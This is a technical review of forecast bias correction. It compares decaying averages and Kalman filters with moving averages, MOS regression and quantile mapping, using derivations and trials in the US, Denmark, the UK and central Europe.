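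Their published code for the hybrid guards against this by running the filter from several random starting points and keeping the final coefficients that best fit the whole training period. This selection favours coefficients that suit all hours of the day, so part of the hybrid's advantage may come from it rather than from the networks. A plain filter with a smaller $W$, or a quadratic regression on the same training data, would have been a more informative comparison.

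## The decaying average in US forecasts and its test against regression

Once its gain has settled, a Kalman filter adjusts its bias estimate each day by a fixed fraction of the difference between the latest forecast error and the current estimate. The US National Weather Service uses this rule without calculating any variances and calls it a decaying average. The service uses it to correct inputs to the National Blend of Models, the starting point for its gridded forecasts. The Blend combines more than one hundred models, according to the service's *National Blend of Models*.

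### One number per grid point

Hamill (2021), in *Comparing and Combining Deterministic Surface Temperature Postprocessing Methods over the United States*, gives the rule as

$$b_t = (1-\alpha)\,b_{t-1} + \alpha\,(f_t - a_t).$$

Here $b_t$ is the estimated bias, $f_t$ is the latest forecast with a known outcome, and $a_t$ is the analysis, a gridded estimate of the actual weather. The correction subtracts $b_t$ from the next forecast. Suppose the estimated bias is 1.0 °C, the latest forecast was 4.0 °C too warm, and $\alpha$ is 0.02. The estimate then rises to 0.98 × 1.0 + 0.02 × 4.0 = 1.06 °C.

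Cui, Toth and colleagues developed the method for the US and Canadian global ensembles and described it in *Bias Correction for Global Ensemble Forecast* (2012). The National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), which run the US weather models, have used the method since 2006.

*Science Behind the National Blend of Models Temperature Elements* (Veenhuis, 2015) describes how the Blend's prototype used the decaying average. Each input model had its own bias estimate for every grid point, lead time and weather element, measured against the same analysis on a 2.5 km grid. A second decaying average tracked the mean absolute error of each corrected model, and models with smaller errors received more weight. If three models have errors of 2, 3 and 4 °C, weights inversely proportional to these errors are 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. Veenhuis also tested more elaborate weighting methods on four years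 of data from 335 stations and found diminishing returns.

The decaying average is attractive mainly for practical reasons. It keeps one number for each combination of model, grid point, lead time and variable, while a 30-day window keeps 30 past errors. It also needs no archive or separate training. *National Blend of Models*, from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), lists the decaying average as one of two bias corrections in the operational system. The other is quantile mapping, which Hamill also tested. Version 5.0 of the blend, which NOAA's National Weather Service announced in 2026, added dewpoint products corrected with a decaying average.

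An error $k$ days older than the newest has weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the value NCEP has used for its global model, the latest 34 days carry half the weight, the latest 60 days 70% and the latest 120 days 91%. These weights fit the National Weather Service's statement to users in April 2026 that the Blend corrects each model using its errors over roughly the past 60 to 120 days, depending on the variable.

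### Where the gain settles

Cui and colleagues call their method a "Kalman filter type algorithm", but Glahn points out in *Determining an Optimal Decay Factor for Bias-Correcting MOS Temperature and Dewpoint Forecasts* that they do not state how it relates to Kalman's original work. For a bias that follows a random walk, the connection can be derived in a few lines.

In the steady state the variance of the bias estimate is the same every day. Let $R$ be this variance before the update and $C$ the variance after it. The formula for the gain, $K = R/(R+V)$, gives $R = KV/(1-K)$, and the update then gives $C = (1-K)R = KV$. Overnight the bias takes another step of variance $W$, so $R = C + W$. Substituting for $R$ and $C$ leaves

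$$\frac{KV}{1-K} = KV + W, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{K^2}{1-K} = \frac{W}{V}.$$

With $r = W/V$, the solution between 0 and 1 is

$$K = \frac{-r + \sqrt{r^2 + 4r}}{2}.$$

For $r = 0.01$ this gives $K = 0.095$. Once the gain reaches this value, the filter's update is the decaying average with $\alpha = K$, whatever the errors are.

The equation also gives the rate of bias drift that a choice of $\alpha$ implies, even if the person choosing it never mentions $W$ or $V$. The table gives that rate for a daily noise of 2.5 °C. The last column is the typical (root-mean-square) distance that the bias moves in 90 days.

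| $\alpha$ | Days that carry half the weight | $W/V$ | Daily step of the bias | Drift in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34 | 0.0004 | 0.05 °C | 0.5 °C |
| 0.05 | 14 | 0.0026 | 0.13 °C | 1.2 °C |
| 0.10 | 7 | 0.0111 | 0.26 °C | 2.5 °C |

The two methods differ until the Kalman gain has settled. If the Kalman filter starts with no prior information about the bias, its first gain is 1, and for the first few days its estimate is close to the plain average of all errors so far. With $W/V = 0.01$, the gain is 0.13 on the tenth day and 0.099 on the twentieth. A decaying average that starts from zero uses the same small gain $\alpha$ from the first update. With $\alpha = 0.02$, it has removed 18% of a constant bias after ten updates and 33% after twenty.

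A model upgrade causes the same difficulty. A forecaster who knows the date of the upgrade can increase the filter's variance on that day, which raises the gain for the next few weeks. The decaying average has no variance to increase, so someone would have to change $\alpha$ by hand and later change it back.

### The filter against a sliding average

The earlier comparison with the plain mean of the last $n$ errors covered a single rate of drift. For any rate, the variance of the predicted next-day bias is $R = KV/(1-K)$ with the filter. With the window it is, as before,

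$$\frac{V}{n} + W\,\frac{(n+1)(2n+1)}{6n}.$$

The second term comes from steps in the bias that the window doesn't fully capture. The step between today and tomorrow comes after all $n$ errors, so the window misses all of it. The step before that affects only the newest error, so the window misses $(n-1)/n$ of it. From the latest step to the earliest, the missed shares are $1, (n-1)/n, \dots, 1/n$, and the sum of their squares is the fraction that multiplies $W$.

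With $W/V = 0.01$, the error in the filter's estimate of the bias has a variance of $0.105V$. The variance is $0.121V$ with the best window, which has 17 days, and $0.138V$ with a 30-day window. The best length is close to $\sqrt{3V/W}$. For a slowly moving bias, the variance is about 15% larger with the best window than with the filter, so the typical error is about 7% larger.

As in the earlier example, that advantage is much smaller in the corrected forecast, because daily noise adds $V$ to each variance. The totals are $1.105V$ for the filter, $1.121V$ for the 17-day window and $1.138V$ for the 30-day window. The filter's RMSE is therefore 0.7% lower than that of the 17-day window, the best of the windows, and 1.5% lower than that of the 30-day window.

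The two estimates also use much the same data. When the forecast verifies, the errors in the 17-day window are nine days old on average, and those in the filter have a weighted average age of 10.5 days. The next table repeats the comparison for other rates of drift. Its last two columns show how much higher the RMSE is with a window than with the filter.

| $W/V$ | Settled gain | Best window | Best window, extra RMSE | 30-day window, extra RMSE |
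|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 55 days | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 17 days | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 6 days | 1.8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 2 days | 2.5% | 110% |

The gap becomes large when the bias changes quickly relative to the noise and the window is much too long. A window of the right length stays within 2.5% of the filter in every row. Most of the benefit therefore comes from adapting at the right speed, and the shape of the weights matters much less.

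A decaying average with the wrong $\alpha$ has the same problem. For a fixed gain $\alpha$, the variance of the predicted bias is

$$\frac{\alpha^2 V + W}{\alpha(2-\alpha)}.$$

If the true $W/V$ is 0.01, a decaying average with $\alpha = 0.02$ has an RMSE 7% above that of the best filter and is worse than the 30-day window. The excess is only 1% with $\alpha = 0.05$ and 1.5% with $\alpha = 0.2$, so an error in $\alpha$ by a factor of two hardly matters.

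The gap also widens when the noise averages out. An energy company may care more about a month's mean temperature than about any single day's. A 30-day mean has much less noise than a single day but keeps all of a persistent bias, so a better estimate of that bias matters more. Similarly, when many stations share one bias, averaging their errors reduces $V$ but not $W$, which moves the problem to a lower row of the table.

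All these numbers are for a plain average and assume that the bias follows a random walk and that the noise is independent from day to day. A regression fitted to the same window also estimates a slope, so it can remove an error that neither the plain nor the decaying average corrects.

### Choosing α at 1,319 stations

Glahn tested the decaying average on forecasts that MOS had already corrected. The MOS regression equations were fitted to long samples, separately for a warm and a cool half-year, but the forecasts they produced still had biases. The data were temperature and dewpoint forecasts for 1,319 stations in the contiguous United States, from January 2011 to May 2012, with lead times of up to 11 days. Glahn tried $\alpha$ values of 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1.

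The MOS temperature forecasts were too cold in the cool season of 2011–12. In the central states the bias reached about 3 °F (1.7 °C) for forecasts 11 days ahead, and a decaying average with $\alpha = 0.05$ reduced it to 0.6 °F (0.3 °C). Across the country, all four values of $\alpha$ reduced the cool-season bias, and the largest, 0.1, reduced it most.

The ranking was different for the errors of individual forecasts. Only 0.025 and 0.05 consistently lowered the mean absolute error. In the cool season, 0.075 and 0.1 made the forecasts worse than plain MOS at lead times beyond six days. They also had more errors above 15 °F.

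The formula for a fixed gain explains most of this. If the true bias is constant, the correction still carries noise with variance $\alpha V/(2-\alpha)$, which is 1.3% of $V$ for $\alpha = 0.025$ and 5.3% for $\alpha = 0.1$. The correction reduces the mean squared error only if the squared bias it removes is larger than this variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 °C at a short lead time, the bias must exceed about 0.5 °C for a correction with $\alpha = 0.1$ to help. If the standard deviation is 6 °C at 11 days, the bias must exceed about 1.4 °C with $\alpha = 0.1$, but only 0.7 °C with $\alpha = 0.025$. A large $\alpha$ can therefore improve tomorrow's forecast and worsen next week's at the same station.

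Glahn also compared running averages of forecasts and observations over periods of up to 30 days. The largest $\alpha$ was best for every period shown longer than one day, as expected once averaging has removed most of the daily noise. A user of monthly means would therefore want a larger $\alpha$ than a user of daily forecasts.

At Appleton, Minnesota, the correction with $\alpha = 0.1$ reached 5 °F (2.8 °C) in March 2011, while the one with $\alpha = 0.025$ never exceeded about 2 °F. In early October the forecasts were much too low for several days, and the correction with $\alpha = 0.1$ climbed to 2.5 °F, but it peaked after the run of low forecasts had ended. Glahn doubted that users would accept corrections that swing so widely and recommended a value between 0.025 and 0.05.

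The test began with a correction of zero on 1 January 2011, and for dewpoint Glahn counted results from 15 January onwards. Two weeks are too short for the correction to get close to the bias with smaller values of $\alpha$. After 14 updates, a decaying average with $\alpha = 0.025$ has covered 30% of the distance to a constant bias, compared with 77% for $\alpha = 0.1$. Over 16 months, the slow start can have affected the results only slightly.

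The October episode also had another cause. MOS switches equations on 1 April and 1 October, and Glahn had carried the correction from the end of March over to October. Glahn (2012), in *Bias Correction of MOS Temperature and Dewpoint Forecasts*, suggests running both sets of equations side by side for a while before each switch, so that the new set has its own bias estimate when it comes into use. Such an overlap would also help with any planned model upgrade, provided the forecasting centre can run both versions for several weeks.

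### Nineteen years of data against the latest errors

Glahn compared versions of one method, whereas Hamill compared the decaying average with regression on the same forecasts. Hamill fitted the regression to far more data than a sliding window would contain.

The forecasts were of 2-metre temperature over the contiguous United States and neighbouring land, on a half-degree grid (roughly 50 km). They came from the control run of version 12 of NOAA's Global Ensemble Forecast System, at lead times of 12 to 120 hours in 12-hour steps. NOAA had used this version to produce reforecasts, which are forecasts for past dates, for every day from 2000 to 2019. This gave a long record from a single version of the model. Hamill used 2000–2018 for training and 2019 for the test. The reference was ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by ECMWF.

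Hamill tested four corrections. For the decaying average, Hamill used the training years to find the best $\alpha$ at each lead time. The choice of $\alpha$ affected the RMSE only slightly, but the best $\alpha$ was larger at shorter lead times. Hamill explains that random errors are small at short lead times, so a few recent days are enough to estimate the bias, and that the bias may follow quickly changing conditions such as soil moisture.

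Quantile mapping replaces a forecast with the analysed temperature of the same rank. If a forecast of 30 °C is warmer than 90% of the model's past forecasts for the season, and 28 °C is warmer than 90% of the analysed temperatures, the corrected forecast is 28 °C. Hamill estimated the two distributions for each grid point, month and lead time from three months of data centred on that month.

The simple regression was MOS with the forecast temperature as its only predictor. It had separate coefficients for every grid point, month and lead time, again from three-month samples in all 19 years. That makes about 1,700 pairs of forecast and analysis for each equation, against 30 in a month-long window at one point. The final method was a regression that included the results of the other two corrections:

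$$\hat a_t = c_0 + c_1 f_t + c_2\, b_t^{\text{DAV}} + c_3\, b_t^{\text{QM}},$$

where $b_t^{\text{DAV}}$ is the bias according to the decaying average and $b_t^{\text{QM}}$ the bias according to quantile mapping.

All four methods reduced both the bias and the RMSE of the raw forecasts. The decaying average had the lowest overall bias. By RMSE, it gained one to three days of lead time, and its three-day forecasts were nearly as good as raw one-day forecasts. Quantile mapping was generally slightly worse than the decaying average.

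Both regressions had a significantly lower RMSE than the decaying average at lead times beyond about a day and a half. The regression with the extra predictors had the lowest RMSE over the whole region, and generally in each season. Hamill expects "modestly improved guidance" from such a combination, so the differences between the corrections are much smaller than the improvement from correcting the raw forecasts.

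The regressions achieved this despite a slight warm bias in 2019, which quantile mapping shared. The forecasts' biases in 2019 apparently differed from those in the 19 training years. The decaying average could adjust to that change because it kept updating with the errors of 2019, while the other methods' coefficients were fixed at the end of 2018.

### What the slope contributes

A regression can beat a less biased method because it also scales the forecast. Subtracting a bias is a regression with the slope fixed at 1. This slope is too high at longer lead times, because when a forecast predicts unusual heat five days ahead, the weather is on average closer to normal than predicted. The estimate that minimizes the expected squared error lies between the forecast and the climatological mean.

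The effect is easy to calculate if forecasts and analyses have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ within the season and a correlation of $\rho$. After a perfect correction of the mean, the error variance with a slope of 1 is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. The best slope is $\rho$, and it lowers the error variance to $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$. The ratio of the two RMSEs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}} .$$

For a correlation of 0.98, which one might find in a one-day forecast, regression reduces the RMSE by only 0.5%. The reduction is 2.5% for a correlation of 0.9 and 5.1% for 0.8.

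Regression keeps its advantage until its squared bias equals the difference between the two error variances, $\sigma^2(1-\rho)^2$, so the break-even bias is $\sigma(1-\rho)$. With $\sigma = 5$ °C, this is 0.1 °C at a correlation of 0.98, 0.5 °C at 0.9 and 1.0 °C at 0.8. A small warm bias can therefore cancel the benefit of the slope on the first day, but not on the fourth. Hamill found this pattern, although the numbers here are only illustrative.

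The regression has a lower RMSE, but multiplying by a slope below 1 makes its forecasts less variable than the weather. Hamill examined this with Taylor diagrams, which show the correlation between forecasts and analyses and the ratio of their standard deviations. For one-day forecasts from July to September 2019, the combined regression's forecasts often varied too little, especially at places where the temperature varied little. Quantile mapping kept the ratio close to 1, as it is designed to do, and the decaying average mostly preserved the variability of the raw forecasts. Hamill suggests that a forecaster who wants to know how extreme a hot or cold spell will be may prefer quantile mapping, despite its larger average error.

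The slope of a regression can also be wrong. At a grid point near Boulder, Colorado, most July temperatures in the training data were high, and these dominated the fit. The few cooler days scattered more widely and did not lie close to the fitted line. The regression therefore predicted in July 2019 that the forecast was too cold on cool days and too warm on warm days, so its correction changed sign with the weather. The decaying average changed least from day to day. Hamill did not correct for the uneven scatter, so a regression that did would probably do better at this grid point.

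Adding the decaying average as a predictor lets the regression respond to recent bias. The combined equation reduces to the decaying-average correction when $c_0 = 0$, $c_1 = 1$, $c_2 = -1$ and $c_3 = 0$, and to simple MOS when $c_2 = c_3 = 0$. The least-squares fit can fall anywhere between the two. With the invented values $c_0 = 1.5$, $c_1 = 0.9$, $c_2 = -0.6$ and $c_3 = 0$, for example, a forecast of 20 °C becomes 19.5 °C if recent forecasts had no bias, and 18.9 °C if they were 1 °C too warm. The long archive determines both the slope and how much of a recent bias usually persists. Hamill added the decaying average and quantile mapping together, so the test does not separate their contributions.

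### How far the result carries

The regressions had a slope and were fitted to a long archive, while the decaying average had no slope and used mainly recent errors. The regressions had the lower RMSE in 2019, but the experiment does not show how well a regression fitted to the last 30 or 60 days would have done, or a Kalman filter that tracks both the intercept and the slope.

The data also made the archive unusually useful, because one version of the model produced all the forecasts and its old errors stayed relevant. The Blend has more than a hundred inputs, and few forecasting models have 19 years of reforecasts from their current version. For a new or frequently changed model, the decaying average may be the only practical option of those tested. ERA5 on a half-degree grid smooths out much of the local detail, such as cold valleys, that makes corrections at individual stations valuable.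 One test year is a small sample of the slow changes in bias that the methods handle differently.

In a 2026 update to the Blend, the National Weather Service gave older days less weight when estimating the distributions for quantile mapping of temperature and dewpoint. This lets the mapping follow a drifting bias, somewhat as the decaying average does. NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* says that version 5.1, planned for autumn 2026, would reduce biases at seasonal transitions, when any correction based on the past two or three months lags.

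### A filter that also uses neighbouring points

The Blend corrects the forecast at each grid point using only past errors at that point. But a bias caused by wet soil or a poor cloud scheme usually extends over hundreds of kilometres, so errors at neighbouring points can help estimate it. In 2020 Hamill wrote experimental code for a Kalman filter that uses these neighbouring errors. He also wrote a script for the plain decaying average, which he describes there as "bog-standard" (Hamill, 2020).

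The data were ECMWF temperature forecasts for the contiguous United States on a half-degree grid, with ERA5 as the reference. The update in the spatial script by Hamill (2020) is, in the notation used here,

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \sum_j K_{ij}\,(f_j - a_j - b_j).$$

The bias at point $i$ changes with the surprises at all points $j$. If $K_{ij}$ is zero for every pair of different points, the formula reduces to the decaying average, with $K_{ii}$ as its $\alpha$.

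The gains depend on two covariance matrices, one for the uncertainty of the biases and one for the random forecast errors, plus the error variance of the analysis. NOAA's control script builds them up in five steps:

1. It runs a separate decaying average at each grid point.
2. It subtracts these bias estimates from the forecasts and calculates how the remaining errors at different points vary together.
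3. It repeats the filter with these error covariances but still treats the biases at different points as independent.
4. It calculates the covariances of the bias estimates themselves.
5. It runs the full filter with both matrices and scores the result.

For one-day forecasts, the script starts with a bias variance of 0.16 and variances of 1 for both the forecast and the analysis. The gain at a single point is then 0.16/(0.16 + 1 + 1) = 0.074, which a comment in the code gives as about 0.08. A companion script from NOAA uses larger forecast variances and smaller bias variances at longer lead times. With the same formula, the gain falls to 0.038 at two days and 0.010 at five, consistent with Hamill's later finding that longer lead times need a smaller $\alpha$.

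An example with two grid points shows why both matrices matter. Suppose the biases have a variance of 0.16 each and a correlation of 0.8, and both forecasts turn out 2 °C warmer than expected. A separate decaying average at each point raises each bias estimate by 0.15 °C. If the random forecast errors at the two points are independent, the spatial filter raises both estimates by 0.25 °C, because two independent errors in the same direction suggest a shared bias. If the random errors have a correlation of 0.9, the filter raises both by only 0.18 °C, because a single badly forecast air mass may have affected both points.

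The grid has almost 8,000 points and each half-year supplies only about 180 days, so many of the estimated covariances between distant points are accidental. The code therefore multiplies each covariance by a factor that falls with distance $d$, a technique known as localisation:

$$\exp\left[-(d/L)^2\right].$$

The first script uses a length $L$ of 200 km for the random errors and 1,300 km for the bias. At a distance of 400 km, the factor is 0.02 for the random errors and 0.91 for the bias. The assumption is that biases extend much further than random errors, and this difference allows neighbouring points to help. The companion script tries lengths from 200 to 800 km for the random errors and from 400 to 1,600 km for the bias.

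The code's estimate of the bias covariance looks doubtful because it comes from the decaying averages of step 1, which still contain some random error. Neighbouring points often share that error, so the estimated covariance reflects shared weather as well as shared bias. The full filter may then give neighbouring points too much weight, and localisation would not remove this effect at short distances.

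The test was well designed. NOAA's script for the final comparison applies gains estimated from 2018 data to forecasts for 2019, at five lead times and in both half-years, and calculates the RMSE, bias and mean absolute error. Another NOAA script scores the plain decaying average on the 2018 forecasts for 16 values of $\alpha$, from 0.01 to 0.16, which would provide a well-tuned baseline. NOAA also computed spatial covariances for version 12 of its ensemble, the version used in the 2021 comparison. A further script by Hamill (2020) outlines a Kalman filter for a regression at each grid point, whose slope and intercept change over time.

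NOAA appears never to have published results for the spatial filter, so it is unclear whether the neighbouring points improved the forecasts. Hamill's 2021 paper does not mention the filter. NOAA's public directory of these files, dated April 2022, includes programs that compare the filter's errors with those of the decaying average.

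## Station trials in Denmark and central Europe

Hamill measured forecasts against a gridded analysis. Two other trials tested Kalman filters on readings from individual stations. The main alternative to the filter was a moving average in Denmark and a regression with about 100 candidate predictors in central Europe.

### A hundred private stations in Denmark

*Local temperature forecasts based on statistical post-processing of numerical weather prediction data* (Alerskans and Kaas, 2021) compared six methods for correcting air temperature forecasts at 100 private weather stations. Alerskans was an industrial doctoral student working with FieldSense, a company whose weather stations help farmers make decisions about their crops (Niels Bohr Institute, 2020). New field stations have no long record, so all six methods use a short period of recent data. The forecasts came from the Global Forecast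 System (GFS), the US weather service's coarse global model, and from HARMONIE, a regional model with a much finer grid.

The simplest method, the moving average, subtracts the mean error over a sliding window. The diurnal filter, like the Norwegian filter with its eight biases, is a Kalman filter for a bias that varies with the time of day. Both methods are meant to correct a bias that lasts for days or weeks.

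The lead-time filter corrects errors that last a much shorter time. It compares the hours of the current forecast that have already passed with observations, and uses the difference to correct the remaining hours. If last night's forecast was 2 °C too warm at five and six this morning, it will probably be too warm at eight as well, whatever the average error over the past month.

For HARMONIE, the moving average removed the longer-term errors better than the diurnal filter did, and for GFS the two were about equal. The best method overall was a moving average followed by the lead-time filter.

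The most likely reason a plain average beat the Kalman filter is that the filter adapted too quickly. When the bias is steady, a filter with a gain of 0.3 adds 18% to the error variance because it follows the daily noise, while a 20-day average adds only 5%. In the earlier calculations, an average over a suitable window came within 2.5% of the best possible filter, so a badly tuned filter can easily do worse than an average. The bias of a fine-resolution model may also differ little between night and afternoon, in which case separate estimates for each time of day add noise without removing much error. GFS probably has a stronger daily cycle in its bias, which would explain why the diurnal filter caught up there.

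*Strengths and weaknesses of MOS, running-mean bias removal, and Kalman filter techniques* (Cheng and Steenburgh, 2007) reports a larger trial, at 145 stations in the western United States in the summer of 2004 and the following winter. Correcting with a Kalman filter was again about as accurate as subtracting the mean error of the last seven days, for temperature, dewpoint and wind. MOS with a long training period was more accurate than either.

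### Errors that last for hours

The Danish combination treats a forecast error as the sum of two parts. Let $b$ be the slow bias and $u_l$ the short-lived error at lead time $l$, so that the total error is $d_l = b + u_l$. The moving average estimates $b$. Let $\rho_h$ be the correlation between short-lived errors $h$ hours apart, and let these errors have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ at every lead time. Once the error at lead time $l$ is known, the best linear prediction of the error $h$ hours later is

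$$\hat d_{l+h} = b + \rho_h\,(d_l - b).$$

Subtracting this prediction from the forecast leaves an RMSE of $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho_h^2}$, compared with $\sigma$ after removing the slow bias alone.

Suppose recent forecasts have been 1.0 °C too warm on average, and the running forecast is now 3.0 °C too warm. In the table, the correlation is assumed to fall by 15% each hour.

| Hours ahead | Correlation | Predicted error | RMSE reduction from the newest error |
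|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.7 °C | 47% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 2.2 °C | 21% |
| 6 | 0.38 | 1.8 °C | 7% |
| 12 | 0.14 | 1.3 °C | 1% |
| 24 | 0.02 | 1.0 °C | 0% |

A single bias estimate with one gain cannot correct both a slowly changing bias and a short-lived error. A decaying average with $\alpha = 0.1$ would raise its estimate from 1.0 to 1.2 °C and leave most of this morning's error in place. Subtracting the full 3.0 °C from every later hour would help at first, but the remaining error would have variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho_h)$, which exceeds $\sigma^2$ once the correlation $\rho_h$ drops below 0.5. In this example, that happens from the fifth hour onwards. One Kalman filter could correct both if its state included a bias that follows a random walk and a separate error that shrinks by a fixed fraction each hour.

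The Danish results varied with lead time in a similar way. *Local temperature forecasts based on post-processing of Numerical Weather Prediction data* (Kaas and Alerskans, 2021), a conference summary of the trial, reports that the bias fell close to zero at all lead times for both models. The standard deviation of the errors fell at all lead times for GFS, while for HARMONIE the "most significant reduction" came in the first six hours. There may have been smaller gains at longer lead times, but the wording suggests that once the slow bias was removed, most of the errors that recent data could still correct in HARMONIE, the finer-resolution model, were short-lived.

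The GFS result may reflect differences in bias between stations rather than longer-lasting errors. Subtracting a constant at one station leaves the standard deviation there unchanged, but subtracting a different constant at each station can reduce the standard deviation across all of them. If station biases have a standard deviation of 1 °C and the errors at each station have one of 2 °C, the pooled standard deviation is 2.2 °C, and removing each station's bias reduces it to 2.0 °C. A coarse model probably has large differences in bias between stations in Denmark, because the country has a long coast and many grid cells mix land and sea.

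The combination also had more data than the moving average alone, because only the lead-time filter used the errors of the running forecast. The combination's advantage may therefore come more from those few recent readings than from the Kalman equations.

An ordinary regression can use the same readings. Schuhen, Thorarinsdottir and Lenkoski (2019), in *Rapid adjustment and post-processing of temperature forecast trajectories*, tested one at 150 sites in the UK and Ireland. The UK Met Office's regional ensemble supplied hourly forecasts up to 36 hours ahead, from four runs a day. The team first corrected each station and lead time with EMOS, trained on the latest 40 days. Each hour they then predicted the remaining errors of the run from its newest known error:

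$$\hat e_l = \alpha + \beta\, e_{l^*},$$

where $l^*$ is the lead time of the latest usable observation. The coefficients came from the errors of 2014 and stayed fixed in the test, which ran from January 2015 to June 2016. Using several past errors instead of one brought no improvement.

At Heathrow Airport, the team examined how long errors persist in the 03 UTC run. The correlation with earlier errors was significant for only four or five hours in forecasts valid around midday, but for 15 to 27 hours in those valid the next morning. When the team stopped updating after 15 hours, the advantage over EMOS was largest in the next few hours and had mostly disappeared after about five. A small gain returned 14 to 18 hours after the last update, so the correlation does not always fall as smoothly as in the table.

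With hourly updates, the benefit lasted to the end of the forecast because the correction for each hour was based on an error only two hours older. The six hours in the Danish result therefore probably depend on how often the forecast is updated as well as on the weather model. Schuhen and colleagues found that at Heathrow, for about two hours after a new run started, the older run with fresh corrections was usually more accurate.

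The hourly corrections improved the mean of the forecast distribution but did not narrow the distribution. An interval that should have contained 84.6% of the observations contained 52.2% with the raw ensemble, 79.3% with EMOS and 87.3% after the hourly corrections, so the corrections changed it from slightly too narrow to slightly too wide.

Fresh observations lose value quickly for wind too. *Local wind speed forecasting at short time horizons* (2025) tested forecasts up to six hours ahead at 278 stations. Those made from station data alone did well at very short range but soon became unreliable. In *Observation-driven correction of numerical weather prediction for marine winds*, Peduto, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to correct GFS winds over the Atlantic with the latest reports from ships, buoys and coastal stations. It reduced the error by 45% one hour ahead and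 13% at 48 hours. Much of the improvement at 48 hours probably comes from correcting persistent GFS errors that the network learned in training, since a two-day-old wind report contains little information about a short-lived error.

### Kalman filtering, MOS and a finer grid in central Europe

In *Effects of Model Resolution and Statistical Postprocessing on Shelter Temperature and Wind Forecasts*, Müller (2011) asked whether a forecasting centre gains more from correcting its model or from refining the grid. The trial covered 1,150 stations from the Dutch plains to the highest Alpine peaks. About 800 of the stations reported wind, and 180 stood in complex terrain. Müller ran a regional model with grid cells of 12 km and 3 km, and used GFS, at about 40 km, as a coarse reference. The comparison covered the first 24 hours of each forecast over one year.

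The Kalman filter tracked only the bias at each forecast hour. MOS had one equation per station for all hours and seasons, with predictors chosen automatically from about 100 model variables at and above the surface. Each equation had more than 6,000 data points per year. Müller avoided separate seasonal equations because the forecast can jump when one equation replaces another, and found that they did not improve the results.

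The mean absolute error for temperature was below 1.5 °C at more than 1,000 stations with MOS, about 750 with the Kalman filter, and 400 to 550 with uncorrected forecasts, depending on the grid. Müller also sorted the stations by RMSE, separately for each method, and the MOS curve lay about 0.5 °C below the filter curve throughout. The average difference per station was therefore also about 0.5 °C, although it varied between stations. At the stations with the best forecasts, where the corrected RMSE was around 1 °C, MOS still reduced the raw error by about 0.5 °C, while the filter reduced it very little.

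Much of this gap came from a few days when the weather changed and the filter was still correcting for the previous conditions. The filter's RMSE over all stations was much higher than that of MOS on those days, but close to it on most days. For example, an error of 1.6 °C on nine days out of ten and 4 °C on the tenth gives an RMSE of 2.0 °C for the whole period.

On almost any day, MOS was also better than the filter by more than 0.5 °C in about 35% of the hourly forecasts. The filter was better by that margin in about 18% of cases in winter and 22% in summer. Müller looked for spells of settled weather in which the filter was consistently better, but found no run of consecutive days when it was. Cheng and Steenburgh, however, found that the filter and the seven-day mean did better than MOS when pools of cold air sat in western American valleys and basins in the cool season. The bias there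 could stay much the same for days, which suits a method that estimates it from the past week. When the large-scale weather pattern changed, MOS was better in their trial too.

For wind speed, the ranking was the same as for temperature, with MOS first, then the filter, then the raw forecast, but MOS had an even larger advantage. MOS and the filter both removed the bias, so they differed in the scatter of their errors. The wind error at a station may depend on the wind's direction and on how strongly the air mixes. MOS can include such predictors, whereas the filter applied the same correction whatever the weather. The finer grid raised the share of forecasts within 1 or 1.5 m/s of the observation by about five percentage points for the raw and filtered forecasts, but hardly at all for MOS.

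In flat terrain, refining the grid from 12 km to 3 km made very little difference to the temperature forecasts. At the 180 stations in complex terrain, it clearly improved the raw forecasts and on some days improved the filtered ones, but the MOS forecasts from the two grids were nearly identical. Müller explains that the two grids often produced different cloud and precipitation in the mountains. MOS can adjust the temperature for systematic errors in the model's cloud, while the filter uses only the temperature error.

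A corrected 12 km temperature forecast was more accurate than an uncorrected 3 km forecast in any terrain, even though the 3 km run needed about 100 times the computing power. The corrected forecast has this advantage only where there is a station. Müller considers it difficult to extend station corrections across mountains, so a finer grid remains valuable for places without observations.

The filter's deficit against MOS may be only partly due to Kalman filtering itself. The filter had one input, while MOS could choose from about 100. Müller also set the filter's variances from the last seven days with the rule of Galanis and Anadranistakis, which tends to push the gain too high. Müller then tried the approach of Libonati and colleagues, in which the step variance is a tuned constant. This approach had an average RMSE of about 1.8 °C, against roughly 1.1 °C in the original Portuguese trial.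 Müller attributes the difference to central Europe's more varied terrain and more frequent weather fronts.

The training data may also have favoured MOS. Müller had 2.5 years of model runs but does not state which dates were used to fit the equations. If they included the test year, MOS had an advantage over the filter, which uses only past data. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because each station had thousands of hourly values.

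### Yesterday's observations and short training periods

Traditional MOS equations often include a recent observation, usually from the day before. Müller fitted the 3 km equations with and without such predictors and found no visible difference in the first 24 hours, when recent observations should help most. Leaving them out makes MOS easier to run, because a missing or faulty reading can no longer spoil the forecast.

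This result may differ from the Danish one because the observations differed in age. The lead-time filter uses errors from the past few hours, while an observation from yesterday is many hours old for most of today's forecast. An average over 24 hours can also hide a short benefit. If fresh observations reduced the RMSE by 20% in the first three hours and had no effect later, the RMSE for the whole day would fall by only about 2%. Müller did not test forecasts that are updated every few hours.

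An observed temperature is also less informative than a forecast error. Yesterday's reading of 8 °C shows a bias only when compared with yesterday's forecast for the same hour, and an equation that contains only today's model output and yesterday's reading cannot make that comparison. Even so, the Norwegian report *Weather dependent statistical adaption of 2 meter temperature forecasts* found that adding the latest observed temperature to a regression slightly improved forecasts 6 to 24 hours ahead at three stations.

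Müller then tried to make MOS as adaptable as the filter by refitting its equations every day to the latest 30 or 90 days. In a 180-day simulation, the 90-day version was better than the 30-day version, but both were less accurate than standard MOS, and on some days they were worse than the raw forecast. This is not surprising, because 30 days contain 720 hourly values but perhaps only a handful of distinct weather situations. With so many candidate predictors, the procedure can easily select one that happened to fit that month. EMOS with one ensemble mean has far fewer coefficients to estimate, so the result is weak evidence about whether a 30-day window is too short for it.

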